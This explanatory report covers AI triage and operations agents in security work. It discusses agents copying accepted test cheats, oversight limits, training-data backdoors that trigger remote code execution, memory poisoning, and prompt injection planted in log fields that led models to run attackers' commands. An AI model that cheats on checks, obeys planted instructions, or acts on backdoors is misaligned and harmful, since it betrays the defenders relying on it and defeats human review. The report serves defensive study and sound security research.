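Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Warnings from honest agents worked well when the file did not mark the cheat as accepted: 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82%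 of agents still cheated after a warning.

Cheating could carry over to a new task. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new agent for each case may limit the effect.

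Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behaviour also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

At Pellworth, one triage agent might close an alert without checking the staff calendar, and the shared case file would list the alert as resolved. Other agents that read the file might then skip the check too. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so nobody knows how often this would happen in triage. If an agent did skip the check for this reason, the log of its own actions would not show the cause, which would lie in another agent's work.

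### A complete log that nobody has time to read

Now suppose that Pellworth fixes its records. It logs everything its agents read, store in memory and send one another, and every stated reason for a decision is the real one. The company has also grown, and its agents now close 10,000 alerts a day, five of them wrongly. Each day the analysts review 100 closed alerts, chosen at random.

Each wrong closure has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the analysts see at least one of the five is therefore

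$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^5 \approx 0.049,$$

or about 4.9% a day. On average, they find the first error after $1/0.049 \approx 20$ days, by which time the agents have wrongly closed about 100 alerts. There is a 22% chance that the analysts find nothing in the first thirty days.

If only ten of the 10,000 alerts were real attacks and the agents wrongly closed five of those ten, they would have missed half the attacks. Their accuracy would still be 99.95%, which would look excellent in a monthly report.

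At five minutes an alert, the sample takes just over eight hours, roughly one analyst's working day. For a 95% chance of catching an error on the day it happens, the team would need to review about 4,500 alerts. That would take 375 hours, and Pellworth's eight analysts have about 46 hours a day between them.

The system is therefore opaque even though Pellworth has not hidden or lost any information. Once an analyst finds one error, she can use the log to search for every other closure with the same cause, but she can't tell from the log where to look for the first one.

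Sampling from the agents' least certain closures could catch more errors. If the 500 least certain closures included four of the five errors, drawing all 100 from that group would catch at least one error on 59% of days. But if an attacker made a login look ordinary, the closure would fall outside the group, so some of the sample should remain random.

Pellworth could also have another model read everything. Li and colleagues tested a jury of three OpenAI models on vulnerability analyses, and gave it the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. The jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and often called the others partially correct. It unanimously accepted one claim that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in C, could make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the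 same null character.

Even a reviewer this poor could be useful if it read everything. If it caught wrong closures at the same rate, 4 in 34, it would flag at least one on about 47% of days, assuming its misses were independent. But if it also flagged 1% of the correct closures, these false alarms would give the analysts another 100 alerts a day to check.

### Reviewers who accept the machine's verdict

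The sampling calculation assumes that an analyst who sees a wrong closure recognises it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it, makes this less likely. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

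The best evidence from security work comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups that judged queues of 25 reported emails. The control group worked without the AI agent, the second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the third received emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, a false positive and a false negative, with plausible but false justifications.

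| Planted error | Missed by analysts who saw the verdict | Missed by control group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email called harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. The analysts were much more likely to miss an attack that the agent had cleared, although they did not simply approve its alarms. This was despite Microsoft telling them that 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

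The trial also found large benefits from the agent, which Microsoft sells. Depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails, assisted analysts found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That estimate assumes the agent closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone, as the product does. Bono argues that showing them to analysts has little benefit because analysts usually agree with the agent. Yet the analysts who saw the wrong verdicts caught 54% of them. Closing those emails unseen removes that check, so whether to do it depends on how often the agent clears a real attack.

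If Pellworth's reviewers also caught only 54% of the wrong closures in their sample, the daily chance of finding one would fall from 4.9% to 2.7%, and the average wait to find one would rise from 20 days to 37. Hiding the agent's verdict until the reviewer has reached her own might prevent some of these misses.

Models that review code have a similar weakness. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran 16,572 audits in which they gave models true or false notes from a code-analysis program. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, because an assurance gives the model a reason to stop looking. False claims that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false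 assurances by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

Better explanations may help people too, although *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts' decisions. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a description of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence display and an optional written reason. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much. Each person judged only four alerts per style. Nobody worked without an explanation, so the study cannot show how much any of the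 styles helped.

People can also lower their standard of evidence without their accuracy changing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that participants who received AI recommendations required less evidence before deciding, although their overall accuracy was similar to that of other participants. Those whose AI support centred on hypotheses kept about the same standard as people with no AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a comparable division of work in one SOC, where an AI companion gathered evidence and drafted reports but analysts made the final decision.

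### One attempt at explainable autonomous defence

Some researchers have tried to build explanations into the defence system itself. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes C-MADF, which learns from past telemetry which events cause which others and uses this causal model to limit the steps an investigation may take. Two trained agents then assess each case, one rewarded for stopping attacks and the other for preventing unjustified disruption.

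C-MADF acts alone only if the two broadly agree and its "Explainability-Transparency Score" is high enough. Otherwise it passes the case to a person. The score is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ETS} = w_1\,\text{Clarity} + w_2\,\text{Completeness} + w_3\,\text{Confidence}.$$

Clarity is higher when a few features account for the decision and small changes in the input do not change how actions are ranked. Completeness depends partly on how many similar situations the system encountered in training, and confidence partly on how closely the two decision-makers agree. None of these measures whether an analyst understands the explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights to match a target based on whether the recommended action was correct and stable, so the score estimates reliability.

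An average can also hide a low score on one component. In an example from the paper, a score of 0.82 is high enough for C-MADF to act alone. If the three components were weighted equally, perfect clarity and confidence would produce that score even with completeness at only 0.46, so the system could act alone in a situation unlike most of those in its training.

On a public dataset of network traffic recorded in a laboratory, C-MADF detected 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases. Three earlier detectors wrongly flagged between 8.4% and 11.2%. Without the causal model, which limits the permitted steps, C-MADF wrongly flagged 59.4%, so the limits improved its decisions on this data. If the 1.8% rate applied to 9,000 honest logins a day at Pellworth, it would still cause 162 unnecessary responses daily.

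These results concern the decisions, not the explanations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two decision-makers could share blind spots, which would raise the score of a wrong answer. They did not test the system with analysts, and they list decision times and override rates as the next things to measure. A trial like Bono's, with planted errors that score well, would show whether the explanations help people catch mistakes.

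## Poisoned data: corrupting what defensive systems learn and remember

Data poisoning means planting false data in what a system learns from, stores or looks up, so that its later decisions are wrong. An honest explanation of such a decision is little help, because the data behind it is false. For example, Pellworth's agent could close an alert because of the false note about the auditors' address, even if it reasoned soundly and reported its reasoning honestly.

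Evasion gets past a defensive system without changing it, while poisoning changes what the system learns. An intruder who signs in to a payroll clerk's account through a computer in her home town evades the login detector, which will still catch the next login from abroad. If the intruder instead slips enough foreign logins into the ninety days of records the detector learns from, the detector is poisoned and may accept the next foreign login, no matter who makes it.

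Unlike a hijacked agent, which pursues an attacker's aim, an agent with poisoned data may still be trying to protect Pellworth. A tampered release of a security tool, such as the one attackers published for the vulnerability scanner Trivy, is a separate problem because it contains malicious code rather than false data.

Poisoning and hijacking overlap in an agent's memory. A note that wrongly lists an address as the auditors' is only poisoning, but a stored instruction to close every alert from that address is both, because it persists and steers the agent. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a demonstration of this. Researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT, which followed them and changed its own stored memories. In later conversations, those memories led ChatGPT to collect the victim's mail and contacts and pass data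 to the researchers. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's network. After such an attack, Pellworth would need to delete the planted note, which would remain after the hijacked session ended, and also prevent later emails from planting another.

Poisoning can make attacks look normal, or cause false alarms that lead defenders to block their own software. It can also make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this last effect as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, where perplexity is how poorly the model predicts the text. The hardest effect to find by testing is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input.

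### Training data and backdoors

Pellworth buys its language models, so it inherits whatever their developers trained them on, including enormous amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would require an impractical number of pages.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

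With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. With 100, none did so reliably. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

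Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, although further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. The team fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

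These results are easy to overstate. Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant), or whether a few hundred documents could teach an agent to take harmful actions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a training set, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

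A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested in the same study whether poisoning could implant a harmful action and whether that action would survive later training. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of that text, and then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that works from a command line. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, giving the attacker remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

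Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a targeted company's name, which the victim's own request would supply. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
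|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned documents behind these figures were ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent were much less effective, at 3.2% for the largest model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites an imitated response more easily than a belief. The prose documents are also harder to filter because they have no distinctive format.

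Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on capability tests, and without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Reaching the 92.7% rate took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The lower rate comes from a single training run with the rare string, and Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger at low doses. A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean post-training, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can install one that works often. The success rate rose with model size at a fixed dose, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable, although a 4-billion-parameter model is too small to tell us much about the leading ones.

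Pellworth cannot inspect its vendor's training data, but it can control what its agents do. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents, giving them few permissions, and checking risky commands before they run, none of which requires knowing the trigger.

### Analysts' labels

Some of the training data in a security pipeline comes from the defenders. Suppose Pellworth's analysts mark each alert as real or false, and the login detector retrains on those labels every month. An outsider cannot submit labels, but can influence them by triggering alerts with harmless activity. If someone connects to a Pellworth server at odd hours 200 times and does nothing, the analysts may correctly mark all 200 alerts as false. The detector may then learn to ignore such connections, and the attacker can use one for a real intrusion.

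*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct version for systems that learn from public ratings. In its invented example, fake accounts give an AI travel agent top ratings whenever it chooses a fraudulent provider. The paper recommends looking for ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, and for sudden shifts in the ratings from one place, but it does not measure how well these checks work.

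Such checks would not catch labels that honest analysts get wrong. Analysts in Bono's phishing trial missed nearly half of the malicious emails that the AI agent had wrongly cleared. If a company trained the next version of the agent on those analysts' labels, the training data would mark many of the agent's mistakes as correct. This could happen without an attacker planting anything, but an attacker whose email got through once would benefit from it.

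Pellworth could exclude some old cases with carefully checked answers from the training data, and test every retrained detector on them before using it. This would catch a detector that no longer recognized a known attack, but not one with a blind spot that none of the old cases covers.

### Shared threat intelligence

Security companies also learn from one another. Many send suspicious files to VirusTotal, which runs each file through many companies' antivirus products and shares the results. This saves work, because no company can study every new file, but it also lets one company's wrong verdict spread to others.

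MITRE ATLAS includes a case called VirusTotal Poisoning. According to the copy of the record published by AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all of them had the same compile time, which suggested a common origin. The researchers found that someone had used a program to generate variants of one original file.

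Many of the variants did not work. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, another copy of the record, states that several companies still began to classify them as the ransomware, and that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognise it. It lists the actor as unknown. The record is good evidence that false samples entered shared data but weaker evidence of harm, because blocking broken ransomware hurts nobody and neither copy reports how much worse any detector became.

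On 6 March 2013, an attacker fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus product began to identify a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

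Batchelder and Jia (2013) explain why the attack worked in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*. Microsoft's automation treated the altered files as disguised malware and built a new detection pattern from their clean parts. The pattern therefore also matched genuine software, which contained the same parts. They counted about 300 altered files between 6 March and 12 April. From 29 April they counted another 2,000 or so junk files, one of which nearly caused another false detection. Two altered files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products.

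Microsoft then taught its systems to recognise altered clean files and required a stronger match before one type of pattern could fire. It also stopped giving files automatic credit for other companies' detections. Batchelder and Jia looked for forged telemetry too but found none.

Two years later, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of carrying out attacks of this kind for more than ten years, secretly altering files to make rivals' products flag clean software. In the story, which iTnews ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he felt were copying his work.

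Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and said that an unknown source had poisoned Kaspersky's own products in 2012. It did acknowledge a public experiment in 2010, in which it uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal to show that other companies copied verdicts without checking them. Kaspersky Lab said it uploaded 20 files. Reuters described 10 and reported that, within a week and a half, all of them had been declared dangerous by as many as 14 companies.

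Boris Sharov, who ran the rival Russian company Dr.Web, gave a similar account of the copying. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports that Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half did. Sharov said it was not clear to him that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous claims.

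The allegation remains unproven. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Batchelder had told his staff not to try to identify the culprit. There is much less doubt that the attacks happened. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, and Avast's chief operating officer described a large range of doctored network drivers.

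These antivirus cases are the best public evidence of poisoning in live defensive systems, though only Microsoft's includes a detailed account of the damage. They caused or aimed at false alarms, and most depended on companies trusting one another's verdicts. No case as well documented shows an attacker poisoning a language model or an agent's memory in a working SOC. The public record may partly reflect which failures people notice, since customers complain when a detector blocks their printers, while a missed attack can go unnoticed.

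### Document stores and agent memory

Pellworth's agent can also search a store of old tickets, internal guides and suppliers' notices. The software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the documents closest to the agent's question, and adds them to the text the model reads. An attacker may therefore need only one document, rather than thousands, if it ranks near the top for the right question.

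Suppose an attacker uses a contractor's stolen account to add a page to Pellworth's internal guide, stating that the backup supplier connects from a certain range of addresses. When an alert mentions one of those addresses, the agent finds the page and closes the alert. Because the page contains no instructions, a filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each document came from, who signed it and how much the company trusts that source. They also recommend flagging sudden bulk additions, near-duplicates and any document that ranks highly for many unrelated questions. Pellworth could go further and require two independent sources before a document can help close an alert. Deleting a false document repairs the store immediately, which is easier than removing a backdoor from a trained model.

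Memory is harder to protect because the agent writes it. Once the agent has copied a false claim from an email into its notes, the claim looks like the agent's own earlier finding. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weakness to agents' trust in their previous outputs. They propose logging every change to memory, as Shah and Kathrotia do, and tagging each answer with the notes the agent used to produce it.

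The tags would make mistakes easier to correct. Suppose the false note about the auditors' address helps close three alerts a week for thirteen weeks before an analyst finds it. With tags, she can reopen exactly those 39 alerts instead of searching through everything the agent closed in that time. If notes expired after thirty days unless someone renewed them, the same note would have affected about 13 alerts, assuming the attacker did not plant it again.

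### A baseline that learns from the attacker

Attackers can also forge the statistics that a system learns from telemetry. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their reported success. If an attacker falsely reports that a secure library failed and a malicious one succeeded, the agent starts recommending the malicious one. Defenders could detect some tampering by comparing the reports that machines sent with those that arrived, or by checking whether any single source dominates the figures.

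Some detectors can learn the wrong lesson from accurate telemetry. Suppose one of Pellworth's detectors watches how much data a file server sends out of the company. It keeps a running average, $m$, as its baseline of normal traffic, and after each measurement $x$ it updates the average to

$$m' = (1-a)\,m + a\,x.$$

The number $a$ sets how quickly the detector adapts. Here it is 0.05, so each new measurement makes up 5% of the new average. The average starts at 100 MB a day, and the alarm sounds when a measurement is more than 30 MB above it. A sudden theft that brings the day's total to 500 MB would set it off.

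An intruder who controls the server can instead keep each day's total exactly at the limit, $x = m + 30$. The update then becomes

$$m' = (1-a)\,m + a\,(m+30) = m + 30a = m + 1.5.$$

Each update raises the average by 1.5 MB, and the alarm limit rises with it. A total of 500 MB passes once the average reaches 470 MB, 370 MB above its starting point. Since $370 / 1.5 \approx 246.7$, this takes 247 updates, or about eight months if the detector updates daily, and the alarm never sounds during that time.

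The intruder can steal data throughout the 247 days by sending it as the extra traffic, which adds up to about 53 GB. If the baseline were fixed at 100 MB, an intruder who stayed just under the alarm threshold would get about 7.4 GB in the same time.

If Pellworth switched to hourly updates and kept the same numbers for hourly traffic, the 247 updates would take about ten days. More frequent retraining therefore gives an attacker more chances to move the baseline, but it does not necessarily shorten the attack. If Pellworth also divided $a$ by 24, each hourly step would be 24 times smaller, and the attack would again take about eight months.

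The attack also depends on controlling nearly every measurement. If every other measurement were an ordinary 100 MB, the average would settle near 130 MB. To get the average to 470 MB, the intruder would need to control about 92.5% of the measurements. That is feasible on a server the intruder has already taken over, where adding traffic every day is easy. It would be much harder if the baseline pooled traffic from hundreds of machines.

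Several simple checks stop this attack or slow it down:

| Check | Result against the attack |
|---|---|
| Keep the original average and alert if the current one is more than 50% higher | Alert after 34 updates |
| Replay a recorded 200 MB theft after each update and alert if the detector misses it | Alert after 47 updates |
| Do not let the average exceed 200 MB without a person's approval | No total above 230 MB passes |
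| Learn only from measurements up to 10 MB above the average | 500 MB passes after 740 updates |
| Alert after 20 measurements in a row above the average | Alert after 20 updates, unless the attacker adapts |

Honest traffic would rarely trigger the last check. If it exceeded its average half the time and the days were independent, it would do so twenty times in a row only about once in a million tries. But an intruder could also avoid triggering the check by alternating between the limit and a value just below the average. The attack would then take 494 updates, twice as long as before. Learning only from modest increases similarly delays the attack without stopping it.

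The first three checks work because they compare the detector with something the new data cannot change. They also take little work. If Pellworth's traffic doubles because it wins many new customers, an analyst gets one alert about the baseline, checks the reason and approves a new reference.

Turning off retraining altogether would be worse, because ordinary traffic would exceed the old limit every day as the company grew, and the analysts would soon ignore the alarm. Pellworth can let the detector adapt to small changes by itself and ask a person to approve large ones. But the reference must come from before the intruder arrived, or the detector will treat the theft as normal from the start.

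## Hijacking through logs and alerts

The intruder needed about eight months to raise a baseline without setting off the alarm. Influencing a triage agent may take a single failed login, because the machine that tries to sign in supplies part of the login record. An attacker can send a sentence in place of the browser name, and the agent will read it when it examines the alert.

### Injection, jailbreaks and stolen credentials

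Attackers often hijack an agent, making it pursue their aims with the permissions its owner gave it, through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in data that a model reads. Either can happen without the other. An injected sentence may only make a model write a misleading summary, and a backdoor from training can make an agent run an attacker's command that appears nowhere in its input.

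The user is the victim of a hijacking, whereas in a jailbreak the user persuades the model to break its developer's rules, for example by helping to write malware. The action a hijacker wants may not break any rule. Pellworth wants its agent to close harmless alerts, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no obvious reason to refuse to close another alert.

Hijacking also differs from stealing the agent's credentials. If a thief copies the agent's access key and uses it from an unfamiliar address, Pellworth can notice and replace the key. A hijacked agent uses its own key from its usual server. Replacing the key would not help, because the new one would go to the same agent, which could read the same planted text again.

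### Why attackers can write in the logs

Instructions planted on a web page reach an agent only if it visits that page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that an attacker needs no extra effort to deliver instructions through a security operations center's logs, because the defenders already record the traffic. The same web request can contain both an attack on a database and an instruction for the model to ignore that attack.

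Errors are especially useful to an attacker because the sender of a failed request chooses much of what gets logged. Well-designed software records the details an engineer needs to find out why the request failed, such as the page requested or the user name entered. Other fields are harder to control. An attacker can change the network address, for example, but cannot write a sentence there.

Cloud services have the same weakness. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) notes that providers record file names and browser descriptions exactly as the customer's software sends them. Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that investigates whenever someone touches a decoy, a storage folder that no honest employee has a reason to open. Decoys produce few false alarms, but they give attackers a reliable way to trigger the agent. If a decoy accepts uploads, an intruder can choose file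 names for the agent to read.

Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the fields the provider generates from those the client supplies. Software would shorten the client's text, mark it as data, and never use the raw text to group events. Their prototype follows this last rule but lacks the other protections, which they consider necessary for production use.

### False authority and misleading summaries

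Pandey and Bhujang tested how well GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, handles hostile text in logs. They generated artificial records of attacks such as password guessing and database intrusions. In each malicious record, they planted a message in one field that an outsider could control.

The messages took four forms. One told the model outright to ignore its earlier instructions, and another claimed to come from someone in authority at the SOC. A third imitated the marker at the end of a log entry and added a false verdict, and the fourth disguised an order as encoded text. The model had to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. The four forms, three tasks and four levels of defence made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious records and 80 harmless ones.

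Plain orders never made the model classify a malicious record as harmless, even with no defence. False claims of authority did so 68% of the time. Orders disguised as encoded text failed in every condition.

All three defences put tags around the fields and told the model that their contents were untrusted data. One also filtered out suspicious phrases before the model read the record, and another limited the model's answer to a fixed set of labels or sentences. The table's last column leaves out the two kinds of message that rarely or never worked.

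| Defence | False authority succeeded in classification | Imitated log ending succeeded in summaries | Average, all messages and tasks | Average, these two kinds of message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Tags | 15% | 75% | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Tags and restricted output | 33% | 38% | 11.8% | 23.5% |

Restricted output was the strongest defence on average. But an attacker would choose a message that works, so the last column is a better guide to the remaining risk. In that column, the phrase filter did about as well as restricted output, and each still let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

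In classification, restricting the output protected less well against false authority than filtering did. The filter can remove a false title before the model reads it, while the restriction applies only to the answer, when the title may already have influenced the model. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having only a few possible answers then leads the model to label more of the doubtful cases "benign". They did not test this explanation, and with 120 records per condition the gap between 22% and 33% could be chance. The gap between 15% with tags alone and 33% with tags and restricted output is much harder to attribute to chance.

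The summaries failed less visibly. When the message imitated the end of a log entry, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It almost never wrote that the event was benign, so a program that checked summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. At Pellworth, the morning shift might read a summary of the night's alerts that mentions a few failed logins and omits the break-in.

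Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from the success rates in earlier research. It predicted that plain orders would make an undefended model misclassify 92% of malicious records, but the real figure was zero. A SOC that tests its agent only with the best-known injection phrases could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. The experiment tested only one older model, with artificial logs and no tools, and the attacker could not revise a message after seeing it fail.

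### From a wrong verdict to a command

An agent with tools can act on a planted instruction as well as misjudge an alert. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants for finding and fixing faults in cloud systems. The agents could read logs and issue commands, but the test software intercepted every command before it took effect. Shah planted instructions in 32 realistic records, such as error logs and build reports, and ran each record five times per model, for 160 trials per model under each set of instructions it was given.

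In the trials for the first three columns, the agent had permission to investigate and fix problems. In the trials for the last column, it was told to report its findings but not fix anything.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Ran the planted command when told not to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
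| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Six of the 32 records were designed to trigger remote code execution. They succeeded at least once against every model except the two from Anthropic, and in 29 of 30 trials each against Llama and Gemini.

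The wording of the planted instruction also affected whether models followed it. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials with one record, but in all five trials with another it obeyed an instruction that cited an invented company procedure. Devstral's stated reason for running one planted command was that the logs documented the solution. An engineer might trust an internal guide for the same reason, but anyone who can cause an error can get their own text into an error log.

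Telling the agents not to make repairs brought the rate to 2% or less for every model except Llama. This instruction is easier to follow than one to ignore malicious text, because the agent does not have to work out who wrote what. But the company then loses the automatic repair it presumably wanted.

These agents could run almost any command, so a production agent with fewer powers should do less damage. Shah also identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in their text, without checking how often the patterns were wrong.

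### Noticing an attack without resisting it

The two Claude models noticed most of the attacks but still ran dangerous commands in 16% to 19% of trials. Shah concludes that detecting an injection and resisting it are separate abilities, but the totals alone do not prove this. Sonnet noticed the attack in 115 of its 160 trials and ran a dangerous command in 31. These add up to only 146, so the two groups of trials might not have overlapped. The same is true of Opus.

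A trial with Gemini gives more direct evidence. The model identified a record as suspicious and removed the web address that the planted command would have sent data to. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system.

Shah also gave the models ten harmless records, five times each. Opus ran dangerous commands in 18% of these trials, slightly more than its 15.6% under attack. Much of its risky behaviour may therefore have had nothing to do with an attacker, although the 14 trials in which it ran the exact planted command are hard to explain without one. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands on the harmless records but did so in 19.4% of trials under attack. It never ran the planted command, but the hostile records seem to have led it to take other risky steps. The harmless records described different faults from the hostile ones, which could explain part of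 that difference.

For Pellworth, it is therefore not enough for the agent to note in its reasoning that a log looks suspicious. Once the agent writes such a note, the surrounding software would have to stop it from acting on the case and pass the case to someone else.

### A false diagnosis with a harmful remedy

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues from the 2026 USENIX Security conference, studied agents that keep computer systems running. These agents respond to an alert by reading telemetry, finding the cause of the fault and proposing or carrying out a repair. The attacker in the study was an outsider who had no account on the company's internal systems and did not know which model the agent used.

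The attacker first searches the public website for pages and forms that accept input. A program then sends faulty requests with the planted text in as many fields as possible, to try to get the text into the logs through the resulting errors. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the attacker's text. Unlike an ordinary intruder, the attacker benefits from triggering alerts, because they activate the agent. The test systems raised an alert after more than 100 failed requests in a minute.

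The planted text contains a plausible but false explanation for the errors and a repair that would leave the system open to attack, such as returning to an old version of a program with a known flaw. The text does not tell the agent to abandon its job, so an agent that adopts the repair may still be trying to fix the fault. This makes the attack a borderline case between poisoned data and hijacking, because the agent acts on a false diagnosis and uses its permissions to make a change that serves the attacker.

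Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three applications, with two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the roughly 20 decisions they checked.

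Sometimes the agents made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had never mentioned, and added it to the explanation. An engineer asked to approve the repair would have seen a correct technical detail supporting a false conclusion.

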